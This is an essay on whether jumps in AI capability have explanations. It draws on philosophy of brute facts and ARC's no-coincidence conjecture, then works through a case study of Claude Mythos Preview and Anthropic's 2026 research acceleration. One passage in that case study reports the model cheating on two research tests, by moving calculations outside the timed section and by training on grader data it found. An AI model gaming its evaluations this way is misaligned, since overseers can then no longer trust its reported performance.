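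The evidence on whether trained networks have short descriptions is mixed. Researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and reported that it had formed an internal model of the board. Such a model would compactly explain how it predicts legal moves. But Krakauer and colleagues point to another study that described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics". They also quote researchers at Anthropic, who found that describing a language model's mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". These two findings fit Wolfram's picture, though a large graph may have a short summary that nobody has found yet.

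The successful explanations of small models are limited evidence against this view. Researchers chose simple tasks partly because they expected to be able to explain them, so we can't infer from their success rate how many of a frontier model's abilities have compact mechanisms.

Fine details are the most plausible brute facts. Meteorologists can explain why a region has wet winters, but nobody expects a short explanation of why the rain began at 3.10 rather than 3.20. Similarly, attention patterns may explain why a model learned to copy a string, while nothing shorter than the training run explains why it did so at step 41,300 rather than step 41,400. A jump in an index that averages many benchmarks is a much coarser fact, so it is less likely to be brute.

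### If we knew that a jump was brute

Barnes (1994), in *Explaining Brute Facts*, held that if researchers somehow found out that a threshold is brute, their understanding of it would not be missing anything. His argument, as *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* quotes it, is that our understanding has a gap only when a fact has a hidden basis that we haven't discovered. He criticised several theories of explanation for turning every brute fact into a mystery. He went further and claimed that we can explain a brute fact by stating that it is brute.

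This last step is hard to accept because it implies that every fact has an explanation. If a fact had no ordinary explanation, we could cite that lack as the explanation. Someone who asks why a model can add at this size, and hears that there is no reason, has learned something but hasn't received an explanation.

Fahrbach (2005), in *Understanding Brute Facts*, agrees with Barnes about the gap but denies that we can explain brute facts. In his example, Smith asks why a fact holds and learns that it has no explanation. Fahrbach thinks Smith understands the fact completely if he also knows everything else about it and its place in nature. Understanding would then be possible without explanation. *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* replies that Smith has gained only knowledge. He understands the world better in the sense that he knows one more truth about it, but he still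 doesn't understand why the fact holds.

That reply seems right, but the knowledge would still be useful. A researcher who knew that a threshold was brute could stop looking for its mechanism and plan to measure such thresholds instead of predicting them. However, Barnes and Fahrbach both discuss someone who already knows that a fact is brute, and no one knows this about any jump in AI. Barnes called facts that merely lack a known explanation "epistemically brute", and nobody has shown that the unexplained jumps are brute in any other way.

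Fahrbach also defends Michael Friedman's older theory that scientists increase understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept as brute. If one rule predicts the thresholds of a hundred abilities, we have to accept only the rule instead of a hundred unrelated facts, and we understand the thresholds much better even if the rule itself has no explanation.

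## The view that no jump may be left unexplained

Suppose again that all 200 models of one size learn to add and that none of the 200 models one size smaller do. Someone who accepts the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has an explanation, will deny that this jump is a brute fact, no matter how long researchers have failed to find an explanation.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the principle its best-known form in his *Monadology* of 1714. He wrote that nothing is the case without a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise, although we usually can't know the reason. The words "and not otherwise" mean that a sufficient reason must answer contrast questions, such as why the jump came at this size rather than another.

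Leibniz applied the principle even where there seems to be no reason for one outcome over another. In an old puzzle, an ass stands exactly midway between two equally good meadows and has no reason to go to either. Leibniz replied that this can't happen, because neither the world nor the animal's insides are perfectly symmetrical, so some difference, perhaps too small to notice, will always send it one way. Training runs fit this picture well, because a difference in random seed can lead two otherwise identical runs to different outcomes.

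A training run's code, data, seed and order of calculation are together a sufficient reason for every ability the model acquires. We can't tell from Leibniz's principle whether any explanation is short enough to use, because he didn't require reasons to be short. He thought the reasons for a contingent truth, one that could have been false, form an endless series that only God can see in full.

### Where the line could fall

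Michael Della Rocca's paper *PSR* (2010) defends the principle by starting from arguments that nearly everyone accepts. Archimedes held that a balance with equal weights at equal distances stays level, because nothing could explain why one side sank rather than the other. People who train networks use a similar argument. If two attention heads in the same layer start with all their weights identical, they receive identical updates and never learn different things, which is one reason to start from random weights.

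If we accept such arguments in some cases and reject them in others, we need a line between facts that must have an explanation and facts that need not have one. Della Rocca argues that if we draw the line arbitrarily, its position is itself a brute fact, and we have assumed that the principle is false. If we draw it for a reason, we have to state that reason, and he doubts that anyone can do so without begging the question. He presents this as a challenge to people who believe in brute facts and doesn't claim to prove that there are none.

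One reply is to decide case by case where explanation can stop, using our best theory of the thing in question. It follows from the update rule that identical heads stay identical, and we don't need to add that a difference would be inexplicable. With uranium, the usual theory gives only a probability of decay, so physicists can accept that one nucleus decays before another for no further reason. Della Rocca could ask why there are reasons in one case but not in the other. A believer in brute facts can answer that there may be no reason. This assumes the principle is false, but the demand for a reason assumes it is true, so neither side is likely to persuade the other.

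### Questions that don't arise

Shamik Dasgupta defends a more limited principle in *Metaphysical Rationalism* (2016). He thinks some facts are not apt for explanation, in roughly the way that definitions are not apt for proof. Mathematicians can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the question of proving the definition of a prime number doesn't arise, so the lack of a proof isn't a gap in mathematics. Dasgupta says the same of facts about what it is to be a certain kind of thing. He calls such facts autonomous and holds that all other facts have explanations that lead back to them.

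A brute fact is different, because we can sensibly ask why it holds, but there is no answer. We can also sensibly ask why Baherwani and colleagues defined the point of emergence by the most probable token, or why a model reached that point when it did. But it makes no sense to ask what mechanism makes reaching that point count as emergence in their sense. This exemption doesn't cover the jump itself, which is an event in a model's history and so must have an explanation even on Dasgupta's more limited principle.

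### Van Inwagen's objection

Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that if every contingent truth has a sufficient explanation, then no truth is contingent. His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some truths are contingent, and let P be the conjunction of all of them, one enormous statement that joins them with "and".
2. P is contingent too, since it would have been false if any one of its parts had been false.
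3. According to the principle, some truth Q is a sufficient explanation of P.
4. Suppose Q is necessary, meaning that it could not have been false. A sufficient explanation guarantees what it explains, and whatever a necessary truth guarantees is also necessary. P would then be necessary, which contradicts step 2.
5. Suppose instead that Q is contingent. Then Q is one of the parts of P, so in explaining P it also explains itself. No contingent truth can do that.
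6. So nothing can explain P. Either the principle is false or there were no contingent truths to begin with.

Step 4 uses a standard rule of modal logic, in which □ means "necessarily":

if □Q and □(Q → P), then □P

Spinoza accepted the conclusion that everything is necessary, and Della Rocca is sympathetic to it. On this view, when we say that another seed would have brought an ability earlier, we are describing something that could never have happened. The statistics still hold, however, because Zhao and colleagues actually trained 200 models of each size and could compare them.

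Another reply denies that a sufficient explanation must guarantee what it explains. Alexander Pruss argues for this in his 2006 book on the principle, and Leibniz himself wrote that reasons can incline without necessitating. Railton's account of radioactive decay also gives an explanation without a guarantee. But the same law and the same probability would have held if the nucleus had not decayed, so they don't explain why it decayed "and not otherwise". This reply therefore keeps the principle in a weaker form than Leibniz's.

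One can also object to P. There may be no conjunction of all contingent truths, just as there is no set of all sets. Or, as Hume suggested about chains of causes, explaining every part may leave nothing to explain about the whole. Each contingent truth could then be explained by another, without end.

Dasgupta could say that Q is an autonomous fact and needs no explanation. But this doesn't help if Q is necessary, because step 4 still applies. Philosophers usually treat facts about what things are as necessary.

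Van Inwagen's objection doesn't threaten the narrower claim that a training run's inputs determine its result, because that claim takes the inputs for granted.

### When a regress does harm

If every explanation cites a further fact that also needs explaining, the chain of explanations goes on forever, returns to its starting point, or stops somewhere. An endless chain is a problem if every link takes for granted what we wanted to explain, but it need not be a problem otherwise.

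Suppose each model in a series is good at mathematics because it learned from solutions written by the model before it. This explains why the latest model is good, given that its predecessor was. It doesn't explain how the ability arose in the first place, however far back the series goes, because each model only passes on an ability that already existed. To explain that, we would have to find where the first solutions came from. It would be a similar mistake to explain a network's ability to add by saying that it contains a part that can add.

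Demanding explanations also does harm if it means rejecting any explanation that cites something still unexplained. By that standard, nobody has ever explained anything. The attention patterns in the Pythia models explain how the models came to copy a string, even though nobody fully knows why the heads learned those patterns when they did. Researchers can stop at any point and keep what they have already explained.

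### A principle and a rule of method

"Always look for an explanation" is an instruction, so it can be more or less useful but not true or false. Kant likewise treated the demand for ever deeper explanations as a guide for inquiry, not a claim about whether the series of explanations is complete.

Someone can accept the principle without following the rule. They may be certain that there is a reason for PaLM's success at 62 billion parameters and still refuse to fund the search for it. A researcher who rejects the principle because they believe in brute facts may still follow the rule, and keep searching in case this jump has an explanation.

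The principle mainly limits what a researcher can conclude about a jump. Researchers can say they found no explanation, but they can't claim that none exists. The principle doesn't help them choose an experiment or decide how much computing time to use. The rule requires them to keep working, but nobody can follow it literally, because a team with a hundred benchmarks and a thousand checkpoints has 100,000 scores, and nearly all of them will differ a little from the ones before. The team needs a way to decide which differences need explaining.

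### Outrageous coincidences

Mathematicians have a rough way to do this. Timothy Gowers proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. He wanted to explain why mathematicians are confident of statements they can't prove, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π in the long run. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, calls his proposal the no-coincidence principle and tries to make it exact in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

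Suppose that 3 made up 11% of the first million decimals of π. We would expect about 100,000 threes, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be 33 standard deviations too many, which is too far off to be luck. There would have to be a reason, but it wouldn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal argument for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved.

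Gowers's principle is much narrower than Leibniz's, since it applies only to coincidences too improbable to be luck. But in those cases it requires a fuller explanation. If a program calculated a million decimals and counted 110,000 threes, each step of the calculation would follow from the one before, but we would still want to know why there were so many.

### The circuit conjecture

Eric Neyman and his colleagues at ARC applied the principle to circuits to turn it into a statement someone could prove or refute. A circuit here takes a string of 0s and 1s, passes it through layers of small gates, and returns a string of the same length. It is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. The strings have 3n bits, and a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

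A typical circuit scrambles its input so thoroughly that we can treat each output as random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. So

probability of P ≈ (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 20, about a million inputs should break the condition, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10^455,000. With the number of layers and gates that ARC suggests, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so we shouldn't expect any of them to have property P by chance alone. But some do, including the circuit that flips every bit, which has the property for the obvious reason that it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

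The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such reason, which a program can check quickly. More exactly, there is a program V that receives a circuit and a string of advice about it. Its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it reads. The program must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
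- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The time limit matters because V could otherwise try all the relevant inputs. For n = 100 there are about 10^60 of them.

If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most theorists doubt that, as do the researchers at ARC. With 99%, V only has to recognise that a circuit is unusual in a way that could produce property P, and doesn't need a proof that the circuit has P. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has P with a probability of about 37%. V may accept it once the advice points out the untouched bits, even if the circuit doesn't have P.

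### What it would mean for neural networks

A trained network predicts text far better than a random one with the same architecture, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about its weights explained it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find such explanations, and would consider changing its research direction if the computational no-coincidence conjecture proved false. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) also connects the conjecture to explaining neural networks. The conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, circuits that nobody can make sense of may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models.

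They also tried to state the conjecture for networks with random weights. To judge what would be a coincidence in such a network, one needs its outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson found that this depends on the activation function σ, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its total input. If two inputs produce uncorrelated signals at one layer of a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is

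(average of σ)² / (average of σ²)

with the averages taken over a bell curve. For ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this is about 0.32, so the outputs never become independent. For tanh, an S-shaped function whose positive and negative values cancel out, it is zero.

In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, a network has property P if none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. This property isn't rare enough. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input and therefore have property P. V can't accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. The problem seems to be the choice of property rather than the general idea. Requiring only half of the output numbers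 to be negative should make the property rare enough. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

Even a proof of the original conjecture wouldn't refute the view that some jumps are brute. The advice can be as long as the circuit or longer. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows the explanation of a network to be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, because it is meant for another program to use. The defender of brute jumps denied only that thresholds have an account much shorter than a table of them, and advice a billion numbers long would not be such an account.

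### Evidence and objections

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small circuits with property P, each had very obvious structure that explained the property. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for anything complicated. ARC had earlier tried a version about networks of points and lines with far too many triangles. According to the discussion accompanying *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that version is true, but for a relatively uninteresting reason.

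Another 2025 essay, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that with one extra assumption the conjecture implies a stronger version, in which V wrongly accepts as small a share of circuits as we like, though the running time may grow very fast as that share shrinks. The essay's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, partly because the stronger version is harder to believe. But a refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which theorists have long failed to do, so one is unlikely soon.

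Some critics appealed to Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn the outcome of many processes is to run them. In their view, most true mathematical statements have no better explanation than that someone checked them. Others pointed out that some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC's researchers replied that a reason need not be a proof, and one critic answered that any system of informal arguments will have its own limits. This is a serious objection to the general form of the principle, but it isn't an example of a circuit that has property P for no reason. An informal note, *refuting NCP*, suggests that the principle holds for many compressible systems but not for everything.

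A more practical difficulty is that a network's weights could in principle be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from them beyond what the network does. Most cryptographers believe this can be done to programs. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching a network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. The essay also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

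### Modest jumps

The no-coincidence principle doesn't apply to ordinary surprises. Jacob Hilton, who defended the conjecture in the discussion, gave the example of ten bits, which can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each possibility has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and the principle doesn't imply that those ten occur for a reason. The same is true of the pattern in the Game of Life that settles down after 1,103 steps. If it settles at all, it must do so after some number of steps, and 1,103 is no more remarkable than the numbers near it.

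The earlier model, which has an even chance of learning each of 100 independent abilities, has about a 3% chance of learning at least 60. If developers train a few dozen such models, at least one will quite likely do this well, and there may be no reason why it was that one rather than another. The chance of learning all 100 is about 1 in 10^30. If that happened, we should conclude that the abilities were not independent, and look for a skill that they share.

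Even when a result has a reason, part of it may still be due to chance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50%. With 2^100 independent outputs, a gap that large could not be luck. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, there are just 1,024 distinct cases, and a gap of one percentage point is well within the normal variation of about 1.6 points. This structure explains how the share could miss 50% by so much, but nothing explains why it came out at 49% rather than 51%, which ARC counts as "unexplainable randomness". Similarly, a success rate across seeds doesn't explain why one run succeeded and the next didn't.

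The 200 successes and 200 failures at neighbouring sizes are a much stronger case. If every run had an even chance at both sizes, the probability of this exact result would be about 1 in 10^120. So size must matter, and by Gowers's principle we would expect a reason why. We can't do a comparable calculation for a jump at the frontier, because we don't know how much results vary between seeds or which curve to extend. If a new model scores ten standard deviations above one curve but only one standard deviation above another, we should find out which curve is wrong before looking for a reason inside the model.

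## A test case: Claude Mythos Preview and the acceleration of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it gave only to selected partners because of its skill at breaking into software. On the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model scored well above the trend of its predecessors. Anthropic, outside commentators and eventually METR all tried to explain why. In April, people asked why one model had scored so high, but by November they were asking why Anthropic's models in general seemed to be improving about twice as fast as before.

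### How Anthropic measured the jump

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, contains the first attempt. Most models have results on only some of the benchmarks in the AECI. The method tolerates these gaps, but a model's AECI score is less certain when few of the benchmarks are close to its level of ability. This was a problem for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

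Anthropic includes in the trend only the models that beat all its earlier ones, which leaves few points. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depends on where Anthropic puts the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

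These two ratios may look like rival estimates of how much progress had sped up, but a step change with no lasting acceleration would produce a similar pair. Let b be the old yearly rate of progress, J the number of points by which the new model stands above the old line, and T the time since the break. A line from the break to the new model rises by bT + J, whereas the old line rises by bT. So

slope ratio = (bT + J) / bT = 1 + (J/b) / T

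Here J/b is the size of the jump in years, about five months for Mythos Preview. The apparent acceleration is larger when the break is closer to the jump. The ratio is about 1.8 if the break comes six months before the new model and about 3.5 if it comes two months before.

The ratio also depends heavily on how we date the model, so size in years is the steadier measure. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was already as capable and we date the model from then, the size of the jump grows from five months to six and a half, while the ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 grows from about 3.5 to more than 11.

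Anthropic checked its result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but how much varied significantly with the data and the method. It didn't know whether later models would follow the steeper trend.

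### What could have lifted the score

Part of the jump could come from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic called this its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. To estimate the error, it recalculated the scores 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were wide. But this procedure can't detect a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as a bias toward tasks that a program can grade.

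Anthropic also caught the model cheating in two research tests. In one, the model moved its calculations outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it found the grader's data and trained on them. Anthropic threw those runs out.

Tests outside the index suggest that much of the gain was real. Opus 4.6 turned known weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably. One outside group tested whether the models could rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four, even though Mythos Preview had little time for experiments. These results make it unlikely that the jump was purely an artifact of the metric, but they don't establish whether 5.8 points is the right size for it. Luck in training could also have contributed, but it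 should mostly average out over hundreds of benchmarks.

The obvious possible cause is a larger model. Leaked material described a new tier of models above Opus, and adding a larger tier raises a company's best score once, which would look like a step change. Outsiders have no reliable figure for the training compute. One guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, is about 10^27 FLOPs, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend. Compute could still be the cause, because a model on the industry's trend could be far above Anthropic's own.

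Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave some outside reviewers more information. The model could also have been larger under this explanation, since a research advance may make a larger model worth training.

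### Why Anthropic ruled out AI help

Anthropic had a particular reason to ask whether AI had helped. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Only AI's contribution counts, so a company that doubled its pace by hiring more people would not have crossed the threshold.

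Anthropic pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself, so any AI help came from weaker models. Early claims that it had independently made major research contributions also proved overstated when examined. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

Anthropic argues that making researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by much less. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But promising ideas also have to work in large experiments, and faster researchers don't add the computing power these need. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise about fortyfold, roughly ten times the reported gain, before overall progress doubled.

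The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt was less sceptical, and estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. We can compare the two estimates if we assume a simple relation:

speed of progress = (productivity)^e

Greenblatt's estimate then implies that e is about 0.4, and Anthropic's implies about 0.19. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's researchers were asked in February how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity, and that their median answer was twofold. With these values of e, doubling productivity would make progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Six months of work at that speed would gain one or two months, but Mythos Preview was five months ahead.

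Todd also judged that AI help was probably too small to explain the jump. He doubts the survey figures because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped up their work. If he is right, AI contributed even less. So even on the assumption less favourable to Anthropic's case, AI help looks like a minor cause of this jump.

### Claude Opus 4.7 returns to the line

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The company extended the old trend, which it had fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

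This comparison counts against any cause that should have affected both models. If a change in the benchmarks had inflated the scores of all new models, Opus 4.7's scores should have risen too. A general acceleration of Anthropic's research should also have raised them, if it was already large enough in April to lift every release by several points. The result fits a cause specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size or a training advance that Anthropic hadn't used for Opus 4.7.

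It doesn't show which of these it was, and it doesn't rule out a slope change that was only beginning. Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, which is very little time for new research to reach a finished model. And if Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on text that Mythos Preview had written, its ordinary score could result from a mixture of causes, with the larger model making up for slower progress elsewhere.

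Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic's method ignores any model that doesn't beat the previous best. Even a series of releases on the old trend line would leave the ratio unchanged until a model overtook Mythos Preview. Anyone who followed only the ratio would have missed the best evidence for a step change.

### Rising estimates through the summer

Anthropic's argument in April was about the models that had helped build Mythos Preview. It dealt much less with what would happen once researchers could use Mythos Preview itself.

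In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Some of these criticisms also apply to Anthropic's April document. Only 18 people answered its survey on whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, and one of them thought it already could.

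Anthropic then reported that its staff had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put this number into several standard economic models, all of which implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of new code was worth as much as a line of old code, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, for the reason Anthropic gave in April.

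By August, Anthropic was much less certain that it was below the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. A private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

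METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites two more of the company's figures: a speedup of at least 1.5 times, from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and a ratio of about 1.7, from the card for a Haiku model. The company's figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a single series. A ratio of AECI slopes includes every cause of faster benchmark growth, while the August estimate concerned the effect of AI on Anthropic's research. But each figure made it harder to maintain that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump.

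### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside attempt to explain the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half METR employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The researchers held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, staffing, code and spending on AI agents. They also saw the scores of unreleased models, which matter most for the trend.

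METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Besides this statistical estimate of benchmark progress, METR gave an overall judgment based on everything it had seen. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

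The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about METR's choice of main method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference arose either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

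METR had not expected to find much acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on ever larger training runs. Doubling the pace should therefore require a remarkable increase in some input. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from a faster increase in training compute, the most obvious explanation.

METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the reason progress sped up. Anthropic could still have been using more compute with every model, and this growth could still account for a large part of its progress both before and after October 2025. Mythos Preview's size could also have contributed to its own jump, because a single large model can be above the trend line without any lasting change in how fast a company increases its compute.

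### From a step to a slope

In November, someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a step change and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi, who had always doubted this account, calls it valid for the public data but says the unreleased models rule it out.

Outsiders knew nothing about these models' scores before METR's report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Their scores help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress, because they extend the line past the point where the two look alike.

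A rough calculation shows why later models were needed. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. The table below shows how many points above the old trend line Anthropic's best model should be under each of three explanations.

| Account | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A step of 5.8 points in April, then the old rate | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Growth at 1.9 times the old rate from October 2025, no step | 6.8 | 13.5 |
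| A step of 5.8 points in April, then 1.63 times the old rate | 5.8 | 10.5 |

In April, the three accounts differ by only one point, so Mythos Preview alone was hardly enough to distinguish them. By October, a pure step and a pure slope change differ by almost eight points. This is why the unreleased models changed the assessment so much, and why it was reasonable to favour a step change in April and abandon that explanation in November.

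The third row comes from a suggestion in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, METR's data rule out only a jump with no change in slope. The third account differs from the pure slope change by only three points in October, which is too little to decide between them with so few models and such wide error bars.

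Two of the plotted versions of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay suspects that they and the public models are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the trend is based on fewer independent observations than there are points on the graph.

A fair comparison also has to date every model the same way. If we plotted public models by their release and unreleased models by the end of their training, the unreleased ones would seem further ahead than they are. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, a difference of about 1.7 points at 15 points a year.

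### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. METR also thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The guess is therefore largely compatible with Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview. Human research could have produced the jump, and AI help could have become the main reason for rapid progress some months later.

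METR's evidence for the role of AI included reports from staff. According to the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With the two values of e above, a twelvefold gain would make progress between 1.6 and 2.7 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 falls in this range, but the range is wide, and the calculation depends on informal polls of the kind METR had criticised in May. Staff also told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people and less from fully autonomous research.

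The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold, because the company's policy counts only the acceleration that AI causes. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the study and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. But if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.4. The central estimate therefore falls short of a doubling, but not by enough for anyone to be confident that Anthropic is below the threshold.

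In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The post argued that Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of one seen across the industry in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and progress roughly doubled in speed. nostalgebraist traces the earlier acceleration almost entirely to OpenAI's models and finds no such change in Anthropic's until late 2025, when Anthropic's speed also roughly doubled. Perhaps the company had only then made large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

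On this account, the two companies each sped up once, at different times but for the same reason. Nobody credits AI coding assistants with the 2024 change, because they weren't good enough then. If they caused the later change, it is an odd coincidence that the two changes were about the same size. The account could also explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, since the earlier trend would then already include the faster growth of OpenAI's models.

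METR's caveats are compatible with this explanation. METR said that other causes were probably important in late 2025, and it lists the reasons for Anthropic's unusually slow growth in 2023–2025 among the things that might make its estimate too high. But its finding on compute makes it less likely that reinforcement learning sped up progress because Anthropic suddenly used much more compute for training overall, since METR should then have seen compute growing faster. Without that faster growth, the gain would have to come from a better method or from using the same compute differently.

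The two explanations also imply different trends. A new training method that arrives once should make the line steeper and then leave it straight. AI help should keep bending the line upwards as the models get better at research, unless diminishing returns cancel out the effect. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which slightly favours AI help. But a year of data from one company is too little to rely on, especially if a step at Mythos Preview makes part of the curve look steeper.

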